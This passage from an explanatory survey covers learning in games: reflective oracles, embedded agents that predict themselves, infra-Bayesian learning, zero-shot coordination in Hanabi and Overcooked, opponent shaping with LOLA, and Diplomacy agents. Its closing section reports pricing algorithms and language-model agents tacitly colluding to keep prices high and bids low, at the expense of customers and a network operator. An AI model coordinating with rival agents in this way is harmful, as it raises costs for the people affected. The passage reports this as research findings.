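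In matching pennies, if the evader shows heads with probability *q*, heads is worth *q* to the matcher and tails is worth 1 − *q*. The formula then gives *q*, so the matcher asks the oracle whether the evader is more likely to show heads, and the evader asks whether the matcher is more likely to show tails. If the oracle answers the matcher with a definite yes, the matcher shows heads. The evader should then show tails, which makes the correct answer no. Only random answers with probability 1/2 are consistent, so the oracle's randomness makes both players mix evenly, though neither intends to randomise.

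Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this works in general. When such players meet in a one-shot game, the oracle's answers to their questions satisfy its rules exactly when their action probabilities form a Nash equilibrium. For every equilibrium, there is an oracle that produces it. In the stag hunt, for example, one oracle leads both hunters to hunt stag, another leads both to hunt hare, and a third leads each to hunt stag with probability 3/4. The hunters reason the same way in all three cases, so the oracle determines which equilibrium they play.

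### A set of policies that contains its own best responses

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem needs a set of policies that includes the best responses to beliefs about that set. Their grim-trigger policies with different dates of first defection form such a set. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that if we add even one policy, tit-for-tat, the set no longer includes the best response to some beliefs. If we add that response too, the other player may hold new beliefs, whose best responses may also be missing, and so on.

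Leike and colleagues, and later Wyeth and colleagues, avoid this by starting with the much larger set of all policies that a program can carry out with the help of one particular reflective oracle. This set includes every computable policy, because a program may ignore the oracle. The argument that it also contains the necessary best responses has three steps.

1. *List the policies.* We can list all the programs, but some of them run forever without choosing an action, and no ordinary program can weed these out. The oracle repairs them instead. Its answers about such a program are those it would give if the program did choose an action with some definite probability. By asking whether that probability is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on, a player can find it to any accuracy. Every program on the list now has a complete policy.
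2. *Form a belief.* Give each policy a positive weight, with the weights adding to 1. A player with the oracle can compute the forecasts of this mixture, so the mixture is itself a policy in the set.
3. *Respond to the belief.* A player with the oracle can also compare the long-run values of its actions against the mixture, as in the one-shot game, and pick the best. The resulting policy is in the set too.

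Wyeth and colleagues say that the mixture, ζ, *dominates* the set. This means that for each policy π in the set, there is a positive number *c* such that ζ gives every sequence of moves at least *c* times the probability that π gives it. Dominance gives the mixture a grain of truth for every opponent in the set, including those who hold the same kind of belief.

The same condition limits how often an opponent can surprise the player. Suppose a policy's weight halves with each extra bit in its program, and the opponent's program has 1,000 bits and doesn't randomise. Then the player can give the opponent's actual move a probability of one half or less in at most about 1,000 rounds, by the argument used for Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Brand and Dowe's matcher, which tries one program at a time, might lose about 2^1000 rounds before reaching the right program.

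With this belief, Wyeth and colleagues can apply Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. In any repeated game with computable payoffs, Bayesian players who know their own payoffs and see one another's actions will, with probability 1, eventually play nearly as they would in some ε-Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about later rounds end up choosing heads and tails with almost equal probability. Leike and colleagues had stated a similar result, but thought that players must also know that the others are all Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues show that this isn't necessary.

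The oracle also helps against the opponents described in the 1990s that no ordinary program can answer optimally. If later payoffs are discounted, every computable opponent has a best response that a program with access to the oracle can carry out.

### Which assumptions of the impossibility results fail

Nachbar proved that players cannot learn to predict every policy in a neutral set and also find their best responses in that set. The set used here meets most of his conditions, but not his assumption that for every policy that randomises, the set contains a deterministic policy that takes only actions to which the first gives a reasonable probability. In matching pennies, that assumption would let us replace a player who mixes evenly with a predictable one, who would lose every round to some opponent.

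Wyeth and colleagues describe a policy that violates this assumption. In round *t*, it queries the oracle for the action program *t* is more likely to take after the same history, then does the opposite. If program *t* never randomises, this policy is certain to act differently from it in round *t*. So no predictable policy in the set can match it in every round. The randomising policies in the set are not always mixtures of predictable policies in the set, so Nachbar's argument does not apply.

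Foster and Young's theorem relies on players almost never being exactly indifferent between two actions when their payoffs come from a continuous range. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their set contains only countably many policies, so payoffs can't vary over all real numbers. They also say the oracle can influence the forecasts enough to make two actions exactly equal in value, because a player's belief includes programs that never choose an action and the oracle determines how those programs are completed.

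This second reply depends heavily on the oracle. Foster and Young asked whether players could learn to predict each other from the record of play alone. Players with a reflective oracle also have its answers, which are already consistent with how all of them will behave.

### When the players don't know the game

The theorem for repeated games assumes that each player knows its own payoffs. A Bayesian player that doesn't know them can play badly even with a grain of truth. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two players play matching pennies without knowing which game it is or that there is another player. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, while the evader always shows heads. The matcher wins two-thirds of the rounds and the evader wins one-third, although either could win every round by adapting to the other.

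Neither player changes its policy because each has a *dogmatic* prior, which assigns a very high probability to its payoff falling to zero forever if it departs from that policy. Even winning a third of the time looks better than that. Both priors give positive probability to the truth, and both players correctly forecast what they see, but they never discover that their belief about departing is false because they never test it.

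Leike and colleagues solve this with *Thompson sampling*. The agent draws one hypothesis about its whole environment at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a block of rounds, then draws again. Each block lasts until the rounds after it would count for only a small share of the total discounted payoff. With a discount factor of 0.6 and a share of 1%, that is ten rounds. The share shrinks over time, so the blocks grow longer. An evader who gave a 99% probability to disaster would still draw a different hypothesis about one block in a hundred, and would then discover that showing tails does no harm.

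If every agent uses Thompson sampling over environments that a program with the oracle can simulate, then for any ε, the probability that each agent's policy is an ε-best response approaches 1. The agents don't need to know the rules, their payoffs or how many opponents they have. The game doesn't have to consist of repeated rounds.

A best response here means one that is best from the current point on, so the result is weaker than it may sound. If an agent playing against grim trigger samples an unlucky hypothesis, it will defect once and lose the opponent's cooperation. It can then satisfy the theorem by defecting forever and earning 1 per round, although it could have earned 3 by never experimenting. The agents also learn little about situations that play doesn't reach, so their policies need not be good responses there.

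### Why would everyone share one oracle?

All of these results require the players to use the *same* reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and say it is hard to see how to justify it. In a stag hunt, if one hunter's oracle predicts that both will hunt stag and the other's predicts that both will hunt hare, the first hunter catches nothing, although each oracle is consistent by itself. Kalai and Lehrer left open why players' priors should contain one another's policies. Here the priors do contain them, but only because the players already share an oracle that fixes one of many consistent patterns of mutual prediction.

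Wyeth and colleagues speculate that a shared oracle might be a reasonable model for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind. They also note that the opponent need not use the oracle. An opponent that runs an ordinary program is in the set anyway, so a lone agent could use its own oracle to learn about that opponent.

Real machines can't contain a reflective oracle, but they can approximate one. Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is *limit-computable*, which means that a program can produce, for each question, a series of guesses that converges to the oracle's answer. Their program builds a table that, at stage *k*, covers the first *k* questions, with answer probabilities rounded to multiples of 1/2^*k*. The program checks the table by running the programs in those questions for *k* steps, and then tries to extend it. If no extension is consistent,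 it goes back and changes an earlier entry. It revises each entry only finitely many times, so every entry eventually settles.

Nobody can tell when an entry has settled. The halting problem is limit-computable in the same sense. We can guess that a program will never stop, run it, and change the guess if it does stop. The guess is eventually right, but a "never" that is unchanged after a million steps could still be wrong. For a reflective oracle, there are also about 10^30 possible tables for the first ten questions alone. Two machines that run the same search but stop at different times may disagree about what each of them will do.

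Limit-computability shows that the theory needs only a program that keeps improving its answers forever. A halting oracle would be more than enough to compute these answers, and Leike and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle can't be used as a halting oracle, because its random answers contain too little information. But the limit-computability theorem doesn't bound the error after any fixed amount of computing, so a designer can't use it to guarantee how well a real agent will play.

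### Agents that also predict themselves

The players described so far are uncertain about everyone's policy except their own. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that are uncertain about their own policy too. Each hypothesis of such an *embedded* agent describes a whole universe, including the agent. The agent updates its beliefs after its own actions as well as its observations, so its actions can be evidence about what others will do.

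This matters when agents resemble each other, perhaps because they are copies of one AI model or have found the same solution to a problem. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 20% chance that its opponent is an exact copy, and that otherwise the opponent's policy is an independent draw from the same prior. Before the agent knows its own policy, a policy with a prior probability of 1% has a 1% chance of being the opponent's. If the agent then learns that it is following this policy itself, the chance that the opponent is too rises to 20.8% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01).

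The standard test case is the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, in which an agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself. Meulemans and colleagues use these payoffs:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the agent knows that its opponent is a perfect copy, it can be sure that both will make the same choice. It therefore expects a payoff of 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so an embedded agent cooperates.

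Agents that only suspect they are twins can learn to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues consider a repeated version in which each agent cares only about the current round. Let *P* be the probability the agent assigns to its opponent being a copy. Cooperating earns 1 more than defecting if the opponent is a copy, and 1 less if it isn't, whatever the opponent does. The expected advantage of cooperating is therefore *P* − (1 − *P*) = 2*P* − 1, so the agent cooperates once *P* is above one half.

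Suppose *P* starts at 0.2. Both agents defect at first, and they always make the same choice because they really are copies. Each round of agreement makes it less likely that they are unrelated agents who happen to act alike. The table shows an example in which the chance that an unrelated opponent would have defected in every round so far falls from 1 to 0.55, 0.325 and 0.2125.

| Round | Probability of a copy | Advantage of cooperating | Choice |
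|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.60 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.31 | −0.38 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.43 | −0.13 | Defect |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.08 | Cooperate |

After that they cooperate in every round, because further agreement only strengthens the belief. If the opponent turns out not to be a copy and defects in round 4, the agent gets 1 unit less than it would have by defecting, rules out the copy hypothesis, and returns to defection.

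Whether the agents eventually cooperate depends on their starting belief. If an unrelated opponent would defect forever with probability 0.1, agents that start with *P* above 1/11 eventually cooperate, and others never do. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high starting value, using a prior that favours short descriptions. A universe with two identical agents has roughly half the description length of one with two different agents of similar complexity, so this prior also favours copies. The argument is weaker for agents from different developers, because they may share some methods but still choose differently in a particular game.

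### Evidence and effects

Decision theorists have long disputed whether the twins should cooperate. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent judges an action by its effects. The twins choose separately, so neither choice affects the other, and defecting adds 1 to a twin's payoff whatever the other does. A causal decision theorist therefore defects. Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent judges an action by how good it would be to learn that it had taken it. A twin that learned it had cooperated could infer that the other had cooperated too, which is better news than learning that both had defected, so an evidential decision theorist cooperates.

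In Meulemans and colleagues' model, evidential and causal agents differ in one step of the calculation. An evidential agent conditions its predictions on its own action, whereas a causal agent treats its action as an intervention from outside and updates its beliefs only on what it observes. Fallenstein and colleagues' players are causal, so two of them defect in the prisoner's dilemma even if they have identical code and share an oracle.

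Defenders of evidential decision theory can point out that a pair of evidential agents earns 2 each, while a pair of causal agents earns 1 each. Defenders of causal decision theory reply that this compares players who face different opponents. A twin whose copy has cooperated would get 3 by defecting, and nothing it does now can change the copy's choice. Both sides can agree that someone who installs one program in both twins should make it cooperate, because the installer does causally affect both choices.

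Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for building their agents on the evidential theory. It allows cooperation that causal agents can't reach, and current AI models are trained to estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. The second reason suggests that agents built from such models might reason evidentially, but it doesn't show that they would be right to.

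The twins are linked only by what each can infer about the other from its own choice, because they don't read each other's code as the programs in a program game do.

### Equilibria between agents that may be alike

Because an embedded agent's action is evidence about the others' choices, its best response may not be part of any Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define a *subjective embedded equilibrium*. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is optimal given its beliefs, including those about how the others' choices are linked to its own, and play never contradicts those beliefs.

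For mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium, each twin needs a belief about what the other would do if the twin itself defected, although neither ever does. One way to supply this belief is to imagine that the twins occasionally slip and defect. Suppose they always slip together, so that both cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. However small ε is, a twin that finds itself defecting concludes that the other is defecting too, so it prefers to cooperate. But if each twin slips independently, a twin that defects should still expect the other to cooperate with probability 1 − ε. It then prefers to defect, so cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. In the limit as ε goes to zero, the twins always cooperate under either belief, so they cannot learn which is right from steady cooperation.

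Meulemans and colleagues also define an *embedded equilibrium*, in which the agents know one another's policies and agree on how those policies may be linked. Every Nash equilibrium of a repeated game is an embedded equilibrium if the agents agree that their policies aren't linked, and mutual cooperation between twins is one if they agree that they always act alike. So agents that know one another's actual policies may still disagree about what is optimal if they disagree about what the others would have done had they themselves acted differently.

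In repeated games where the agents see all actions and know their own payoffs, Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. If the agents all start with the same beliefs, their play also comes close to that of an embedded equilibrium. To provide suitable beliefs, Meulemans and colleagues extend the reflective oracle to hypotheses about whole universes. They also prove that an alternative exists, the *reflective universal inductor*, which can make consistent forecasts about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor.

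The concept predicts almost nothing when the agents don't know the game. Meulemans and colleagues prove that *any* combination of deterministic policies is then a subjective embedded equilibrium for some choice of beliefs. Each agent, like Leike and colleagues' evader, may believe that doing anything else would be disastrous. The same is true of subjective versions of Nash equilibrium, so evidential reasoning isn't the cause. Meulemans and colleagues suggest adapting Thompson sampling to embedded agents but leave this to future work.

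### Hypotheses that describe only part of an opponent

Reflective oracles and embedded agents both require some hypothesis to describe the opponent completely. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, drops this requirement. Each hypothesis is a *set* of probability distributions, so it can specify some features of the opponent and leave the rest open. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected payoff over the distributions in the set.

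Suppose the evader in matching pennies shows heads in every odd-numbered round and does something very complicated in the even-numbered ones. A partial hypothesis could be that the evader shows heads in odd rounds and anything at all in even rounds. Under this hypothesis, the matcher's policy with the best worst case is to show heads in odd rounds and choose heads or tails with equal probability in even rounds, which earns an average of (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. A matcher who assumed nothing about the evader would randomise this way in every round and earn 0.5. An ordinary Bayesian matcher, whose hypotheses all include forecasts for the even rounds, might act on a wrong forecast there. If the evader could predict this matcher's choices, the matcher would lose every even round and average at most 0.5.

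This applies von Neumann's safe play only to what the player doesn't know. The agent gets its security level if its hypothesis allows the opponent to do anything, and plays an ordinary best response if the hypothesis describes the opponent completely. The agent can start with many partial hypotheses and should learn to get, in the long run, at least the payoff that any true one among them guarantees. Two such agents could learn about each other without either having a full description of the other's reasoning, as long as each has a hypothesis that captures some useful regularity in the other's behaviour.

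In the simplified poker hand, the plan that looked safest to the second player before the deal no longer looked safest after a bet. Kosoy and Appel's update rule keeps track of what the policy would have earned in the situations that didn't arise, so the player has no reason to abandon the original plan.

Kosoy has proved that such learning is possible in some simpler settings. In 2024, she studied repeated choices in which each action has a set of possible outcome distributions, and an adversary picks one from that set each round. For certain families of hypotheses, her algorithm's average payoff approaches the best worst-case payoff under the true hypothesis. These results guarantee a minimum payoff for a single learner, but they don't show what two such learners will do when they meet in a game with overlapping interests.

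*Infra-Bayesian haggling*, a proposal that Hanna Gabor described in 2024 from an idea of Kosoy's, concerns that case. Each agent acts on the hypothesis with the highest payoff that the evidence still allows, and moves to a less ambitious one when play contradicts it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, an agent might begin with "the opponent will cooperate even if I always defect", which would give it 5 a round. If both agents try this, play quickly contradicts it. They might next try "the opponent will always cooperate if I cooperate every second round", which would give an average of 4, and then "the opponent will always cooperate if I do", which would give 3. If they reach the last hypothesis together, play confirms it and they continue to cooperate.

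Informal argument suggests that agents of this kind will generally settle on an outcome that can't be improved for one without hurting another, but this remains a conjecture. Even if it is true, the outcome may favour one agent. Suppose one agent lowers its demands faster and is already cooperating in every round while the other still cooperates only every second round. The slower agent gets the 4 it was hoping for and has no reason to concede more. The faster one may come to accept "the opponent will cooperate half the time if I always cooperate", which would give it only 1.5.

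## From 2018: learning agents with partners and mixed motives

Poker and Go programs become strong by playing against copies of themselves. This works well in two-player zero-sum games, because a human opponent's mistakes can only help a program that is ready for the best reply. But when the players share a goal, an unexpected move can hurt both. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a game in which an AI goes left or right and then a person does the same. In the competitive version, the AI picks the branch that guarantees it at least 3, and it gets 7 if the person replies badly. In the cooperative version, the AI picks the branch where good play by both would earn 8, but both get 1 if the person replies badly.

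Two agents may each play perfectly with the partners they trained with and still fail when they play together.

### Ten levers

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, explain this with a game for two strangers. Each picks one of ten levers, and they each score 1 if they pick the same lever and 0 otherwise. An agent that trains with a copy of itself soon settles on some lever, perhaps the fourth, and scores 1 every time. Another agent, trained separately, might settle on the seventh. Each convention is a Nash equilibrium, but when the two agents meet they score 0. The payoffs in the stag hunt give the hunters a reason to prefer one equilibrium, but the payoffs here don't. In a two-player zero-sum game, the agents could have learned different equilibria without either doing worse on average.

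Now suppose one of the levers is worth only 0.9. An agent trained for the highest score with a copy of itself will never choose it. But it is the only lever that two strangers can both single out without talking first. If each picks one of the other nine at random, their expected score is 1/9, or about 0.11, while if both pick the odd one they get 0.9.

Hu and colleagues' method, *other-play*, finds this answer by training an agent with a copy of itself that sees the game under different labels. It looks for the policy that maximises

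E_φ [*J*(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where *J* is the partners' expected score, π₁ and π₂ are their parts of the policy, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. An agent that favours the fourth lever then has a partner that favours any of the nine equally often, so the convention stops paying.

The main test was *Hanabi*, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another a limited number of hints about colours and numbers. Swapping the colours doesn't change the game, so other-play shuffles them. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each method, varying the network design and the random seed. The "extra task" in the table is predicting whether a card is playable.

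| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with extra task and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play agents had invented private codes. One agent hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner in the test took the hint to mean "play your second card".

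Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a leading self-play agent, averaging 15.75 with the first and 9.15 with the second. The sample is small, but the other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 matched deals and tied on two. The self-play agent in this test scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so playing well with similar agents did not make it a good partner for people.

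### Agreeing on a method instead of a policy

Other-play relies on the partner's designer having used it too, and it doesn't tell an agent what its partner's policy is. An agent that pulls the 0.9 lever gets nothing from a self-play partner that always pulls the fourth lever. The same weakness appears in three-player Hanabi. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that other-play agents scored 23.98 with their training partners, 17.36 with agents from other training runs, and 12.18 with a program that imitates people.

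Two companies that agreed on other-play might not also have to share their code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) wrote 22 versions of the method for the cooperative card game Yokai, varying details that programmers often choose differently. Half of the versions played too badly with themselves to be worth testing further. Among the rest, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. In this game, then, the designers could agree on much less than a shared policy. Wolski and colleagues tested only one game and one such method, and varied the code themselves instead of asking independent teams to write it.

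Language models may already have such an agreement. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write programs that would work well with unfamiliar partners. The agents could test a program only by pairing it with itself. The table gives average scores in the nine-card version of Yokai with perfect memory, and in one kitchen from Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game. A "stranger" is a program produced by another run of the same method.

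| Method | Yokai: with itself | Yokai: with a stranger | Kitchen: with itself | Kitchen: with a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 7.5 | 1.6 | 145 | −81 |
| Other-play | 6.6 | 4.8 | 121 | −3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.5 | 7.3 | 161 | 155 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 174 | 172 |

Two runs of one model share the same training, so they may choose the same convention. But Chirra and colleagues found that programs written by models from different families were also compatible. The models don't seem to have memorised solutions either, since GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens in the benchmark.

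For Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues also gave the coding agents a written set of human players' conventions. When paired with a bot that follows those conventions, the resulting programs did better than earlier methods. They scored below the strongest methods when each method's agents played together.

### Cooking with people

Carroll and colleagues had tested agents with human partners in an earlier cooking game based on *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and deliver it for 20 points. For each of five kitchens, they collected about 16 games between people, trained a network to imitate the play in about half of those games, and then trained an agent to work with that imitation. They compared this agent with one trained by self-play and another trained with a small population of agents.

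Sixty people each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained on the human model scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as the better of its rivals in the other two. Its overall lead over both rivals was statistically significant, but the researchers had first removed 41 games, some of them broken and many with people who weren't trying to cooperate. With the uncooperative games included, its lead over the self-play agent narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.06).

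The self-play agents often failed in simple ways. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually played as if everyone would walk in one direction, and they kept bumping into people who came the other way until the person moved. In another kitchen, an agent stood waiting for soup from the upper pot while the person filled the lower one.

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, attribute most failures in the original game to situations that the agents hadn't met in training, and conclude that the game isn't a good test of coordination. These failures therefore don't show that an agent needs to know its partner's policy in advance. An agent that can see a cook walking towards it can step aside without that knowledge, as long as it has learned how.

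### The least a player must know

How much of a partner's policy does an agent need to know, then? Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Who Needs to Know?*, give an exact answer. A driver must know which side of the road other people use, but not where they are going. Lauffer and colleagues put two of a partner's policies in the same *strategic equivalence class* if they have exactly the same best responses:

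π ~ π′ if and only if BR(π) = BR(π′).

A player needs to know only which class the partner's policy is in to work out all of their own best responses. In one of Lauffer and colleagues' example games, both players receive the amount shown.

| | Y plays C | Y plays D | Y plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| X plays A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X plays B | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If Y plays D with probability *d*, X earns 1 − *d* from A and *d* from B. Y has infinitely many mixed strategies, but they fall into only three classes according to X's best response. X should play A if *d* is below one half, B if it is above, and either if it is exactly one half. A partner who always plays C and one who always plays E never do the same thing, but X should play A against both.

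A player who wants only one best response needs even less information. A and B are equally good when *d* is exactly one half, so X can safely play A after learning only that *d* is at most one half.

The definition also works when interests conflict. All policies in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma belong to one class. In the repeated version, with the discount factor of 0.6 used earlier, unconditional cooperation, grim trigger and tit-for-tat are in three different classes.

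Lauffer and colleagues computed the classes for several small kitchens. In one, where the tomato must go into the pot exactly one step before the onion, there are two classes, depending on which cook fetches which vegetable. If the pot blocks the cooks' view of each other, there are six, because the cooks must also have settled on one of three possible times. In a ring-shaped kitchen where everything is visible, there is only one class, because each cook can watch the other and respond without knowing anything in advance.

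That last result covers only a very short game and partners who play well, even after small slips, so it doesn't contradict the collisions that Carroll and colleagues saw. It shows that the necessary information is visible, but not that a trained agent will use it. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge matters in Overcooked only when the cooks must choose between incompatible plans at the same moment, which is rare when they can see each other.

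A recent agent learns much of what it needs to know about its partner by watching. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained it in many kitchens with partners at different stages of training, and also had it predict what would happen next. The agent's internal state came to reflect how skilled its partner was. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot if the partner was well trained. With a less capable partner, it was more likely to walk to another pot to make sure that at least one soup got finished. In a study with 73 people, it scored higher than the five other agents tested. Zhang and colleagues note that it picks up a partner's broad level of skill, not detailed intentions, but a choice like the one between pots depends on the broad level.

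### Shaping how the opponent learns

Partners with a common goal benefit from being predictable to each other. When their interests only partly overlap, an agent may also benefit from changing what the other one learns. Ordinary learning agents instead treat the other player as a fixed part of the environment, and in the repeated prisoner's dilemma they usually learn to defect.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a method known as LOLA, which they presented at a conference in 2018. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine the two agents' policies, and *V*₁ and *V*₂ their expected payoffs. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to raise *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent adjusts it to raise

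*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇_θ₂ *V*₂(θ₁, θ₂).

Here Δθ₂ is the step the opponent is about to take to improve its own payoff, and η is the size of that step. The LOLA agent can influence the step because it depends on θ₁.

A simplified case shows what this adds. Suppose the opponent cooperates in each round with probability *q*. The agent always defects after a defection, and cooperates with probability *d* after the opponent has cooperated. With the usual payoffs, their long-run averages are

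*V*₁ = 1 + 4*q* − *dq* − *dq*² and *V*₂ = 1 − *q* + 4*dq* − *dq*².

Take *q* = *d* = 0.5. If the opponent's cooperation is held fixed, *V*₁ falls at a rate of 0.75 as *d* rises, so the agent should reciprocate less. But *V*₁ rises at a rate of 3 with the opponent's cooperation, and each unit of *d* adds 3η to the opponent's next step towards cooperating. The total slope for the LOLA agent is therefore −0.75 + 9η, and it reciprocates more if η is greater than 1/12.

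In Foerster and colleagues' experiments with the iterated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of ordinary learners ended up defecting, while pairs of LOLA agents learned something close to tit-for-tat. LOLA also earned the highest average payoff in a tournament against other learning methods in this game. In repeated matching pennies, two LOLA agents reached the equilibrium.

In its basic form, LOLA requires an agent to know its opponent's parameters and how the opponent will update them. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that estimates the parameters from the opponent's actions, and cooperation still emerged. The assumption about how the opponent learns is harder to remove. Each LOLA agent assumes the other is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without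 being shaped in return. LOLA can also push a pair of agents away from a stable resting point.

### Cooperation that depends on not being told

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found a way to avoid assumptions about how the opponent learns. They trained networks that took the whole history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma as input. The opponent was another learning agent in half the games and a randomly drawn fixed policy that depended only on the previous round in the other half. The agents had to work out from play which kind of opponent they had. The learning agents came to cooperate with each other.

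In a second version, the researchers gave each agent the exact policy of any fixed opponent and told it when it was facing another learner. These agents ended up defecting against each other, as did agents that had trained only with another learner.

Weis and colleagues explain why knowing the opponent reduces cooperation. An agent that doesn't know its opponent has to adapt during the game, which leaves it open to *extortion*, in which the other player rewards it just enough to keep it cooperating while taking the larger share. When the researchers froze an adaptable agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it. They then trained two extortionists against each other, and each pushed the other towards cooperation. Agents that know from the start whom they face have no need to adapt, so this pressure to cooperate doesn't arise.

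The information changed what *both* agents learned to do over thousands of games, so these results don't imply that a player would do better by ignoring information that it alone had received. The agents knew that they were facing a learner but didn't know its policy. Like Kang's language models, they did best when they formed a view of the opponent from the history. Weis and colleagues relate the outcome to the subjective equilibria of embedded agents.

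### Diplomacy and human conventions

The board game *Diplomacy* combines the problems of conventions and conflicting interests. Seven players compete for control of Europe and write their orders in secret. They need each other's help to get far, but their promises aren't binding. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

In 2021, Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook AI trained an agent for this version of Diplomacy without any human games. It learned to play well with copies of itself, but its play was incompatible with that of agents that had started from human data. Bakhtin and colleagues took this as evidence that Diplomacy has several equilibria, and that self-play alone may not lead to the one people use.

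During planning and training, their next agent, Diplodocus, maximised its expected payoff minus a penalty for departing from a policy that imitates people. The formula resembles magnetic mirror descent, with human play in place of the even mix. In a 2022 tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus scored higher on average than everyone who played more than two games. A statistical model of the players' strength ranked them first and third. The imitation policy only roughly matched what people do, but that was enough to rule out strategies that make sense only among machines.

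### Agents that learn to keep prices high

Agents that interact only with one another may settle into a stable pattern without anyone giving them their rivals' policies. In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues published simulations of firms that left their pricing to simple learning algorithms. The algorithms learned by trial and error, without communicating, and consistently came to charge more than competitive prices. If one undercut the others, the rest cut their prices for a while and then gradually raised them again. This reciprocity, which resembles tit-for-tat, keeps customers paying more.

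Language models can reach similar arrangements much faster. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), copies of Gemini Pro played two games in separate sessions, so no agent could see another's reasoning or payoffs. One was a *Cournot* game, in which each player chooses a quantity and the total affects everyone's price. In a two-player example, an agent that chooses *x* when the total is *X* earns *x*(15 − *X*).

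The agents started at the Nash equilibrium, where each chooses 5 and earns 25. In round 2, one of them cut its quantity to 4, and by round 5 both had moved to 3.75, which earns each about 28.1. The researchers then made one player raise its quantity to 5.625, its most profitable reply to 3.75. The other responded by raising its own to 5, and returned to 3.75 after the first had lowered its quantity. Cooperation broke down in the last two rounds, when it could bring little or no future profit.

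The outcome depended heavily on the prompt. Agents told to maximise their payoff in the current round went to the Nash equilibrium. Those told only to maximise their total payoff over all rounds changed their choices slowly and cautiously. In the second game, players bid for shares of a network's capacity. The cooperative prompt for this game included an explanation that everyone gains if all bids fall together and advice to punish anyone who took advantage, so the agents did not discover cooperation by themselves.

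The agents also needed to see what each of the others did. In games with more than two players, they behaved erratically if they saw only the total, although the total is all that a player needs to work out its payoff and its best response to the others' current choices.

Yao and colleagues call the cooperative result the social optimum, but they count only the agents' payoffs. Suppose the Cournot players are two firms with no costs, selling at a price of 15 minus their total output. Cooperation raises the price from 5 to 7.5 and the firms' combined profit from 50 to about 56. The customers' gain from trade, which is the most they would pay minus what they do pay, falls from 50 to about 28. In the bidding game, two agents that each value the whole capacity at 2 each bid 0.5 at the Nash equilibrium. If both bid 0.1 instead, each agent's payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the network operator's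 revenue falls from 1 to 0.2.
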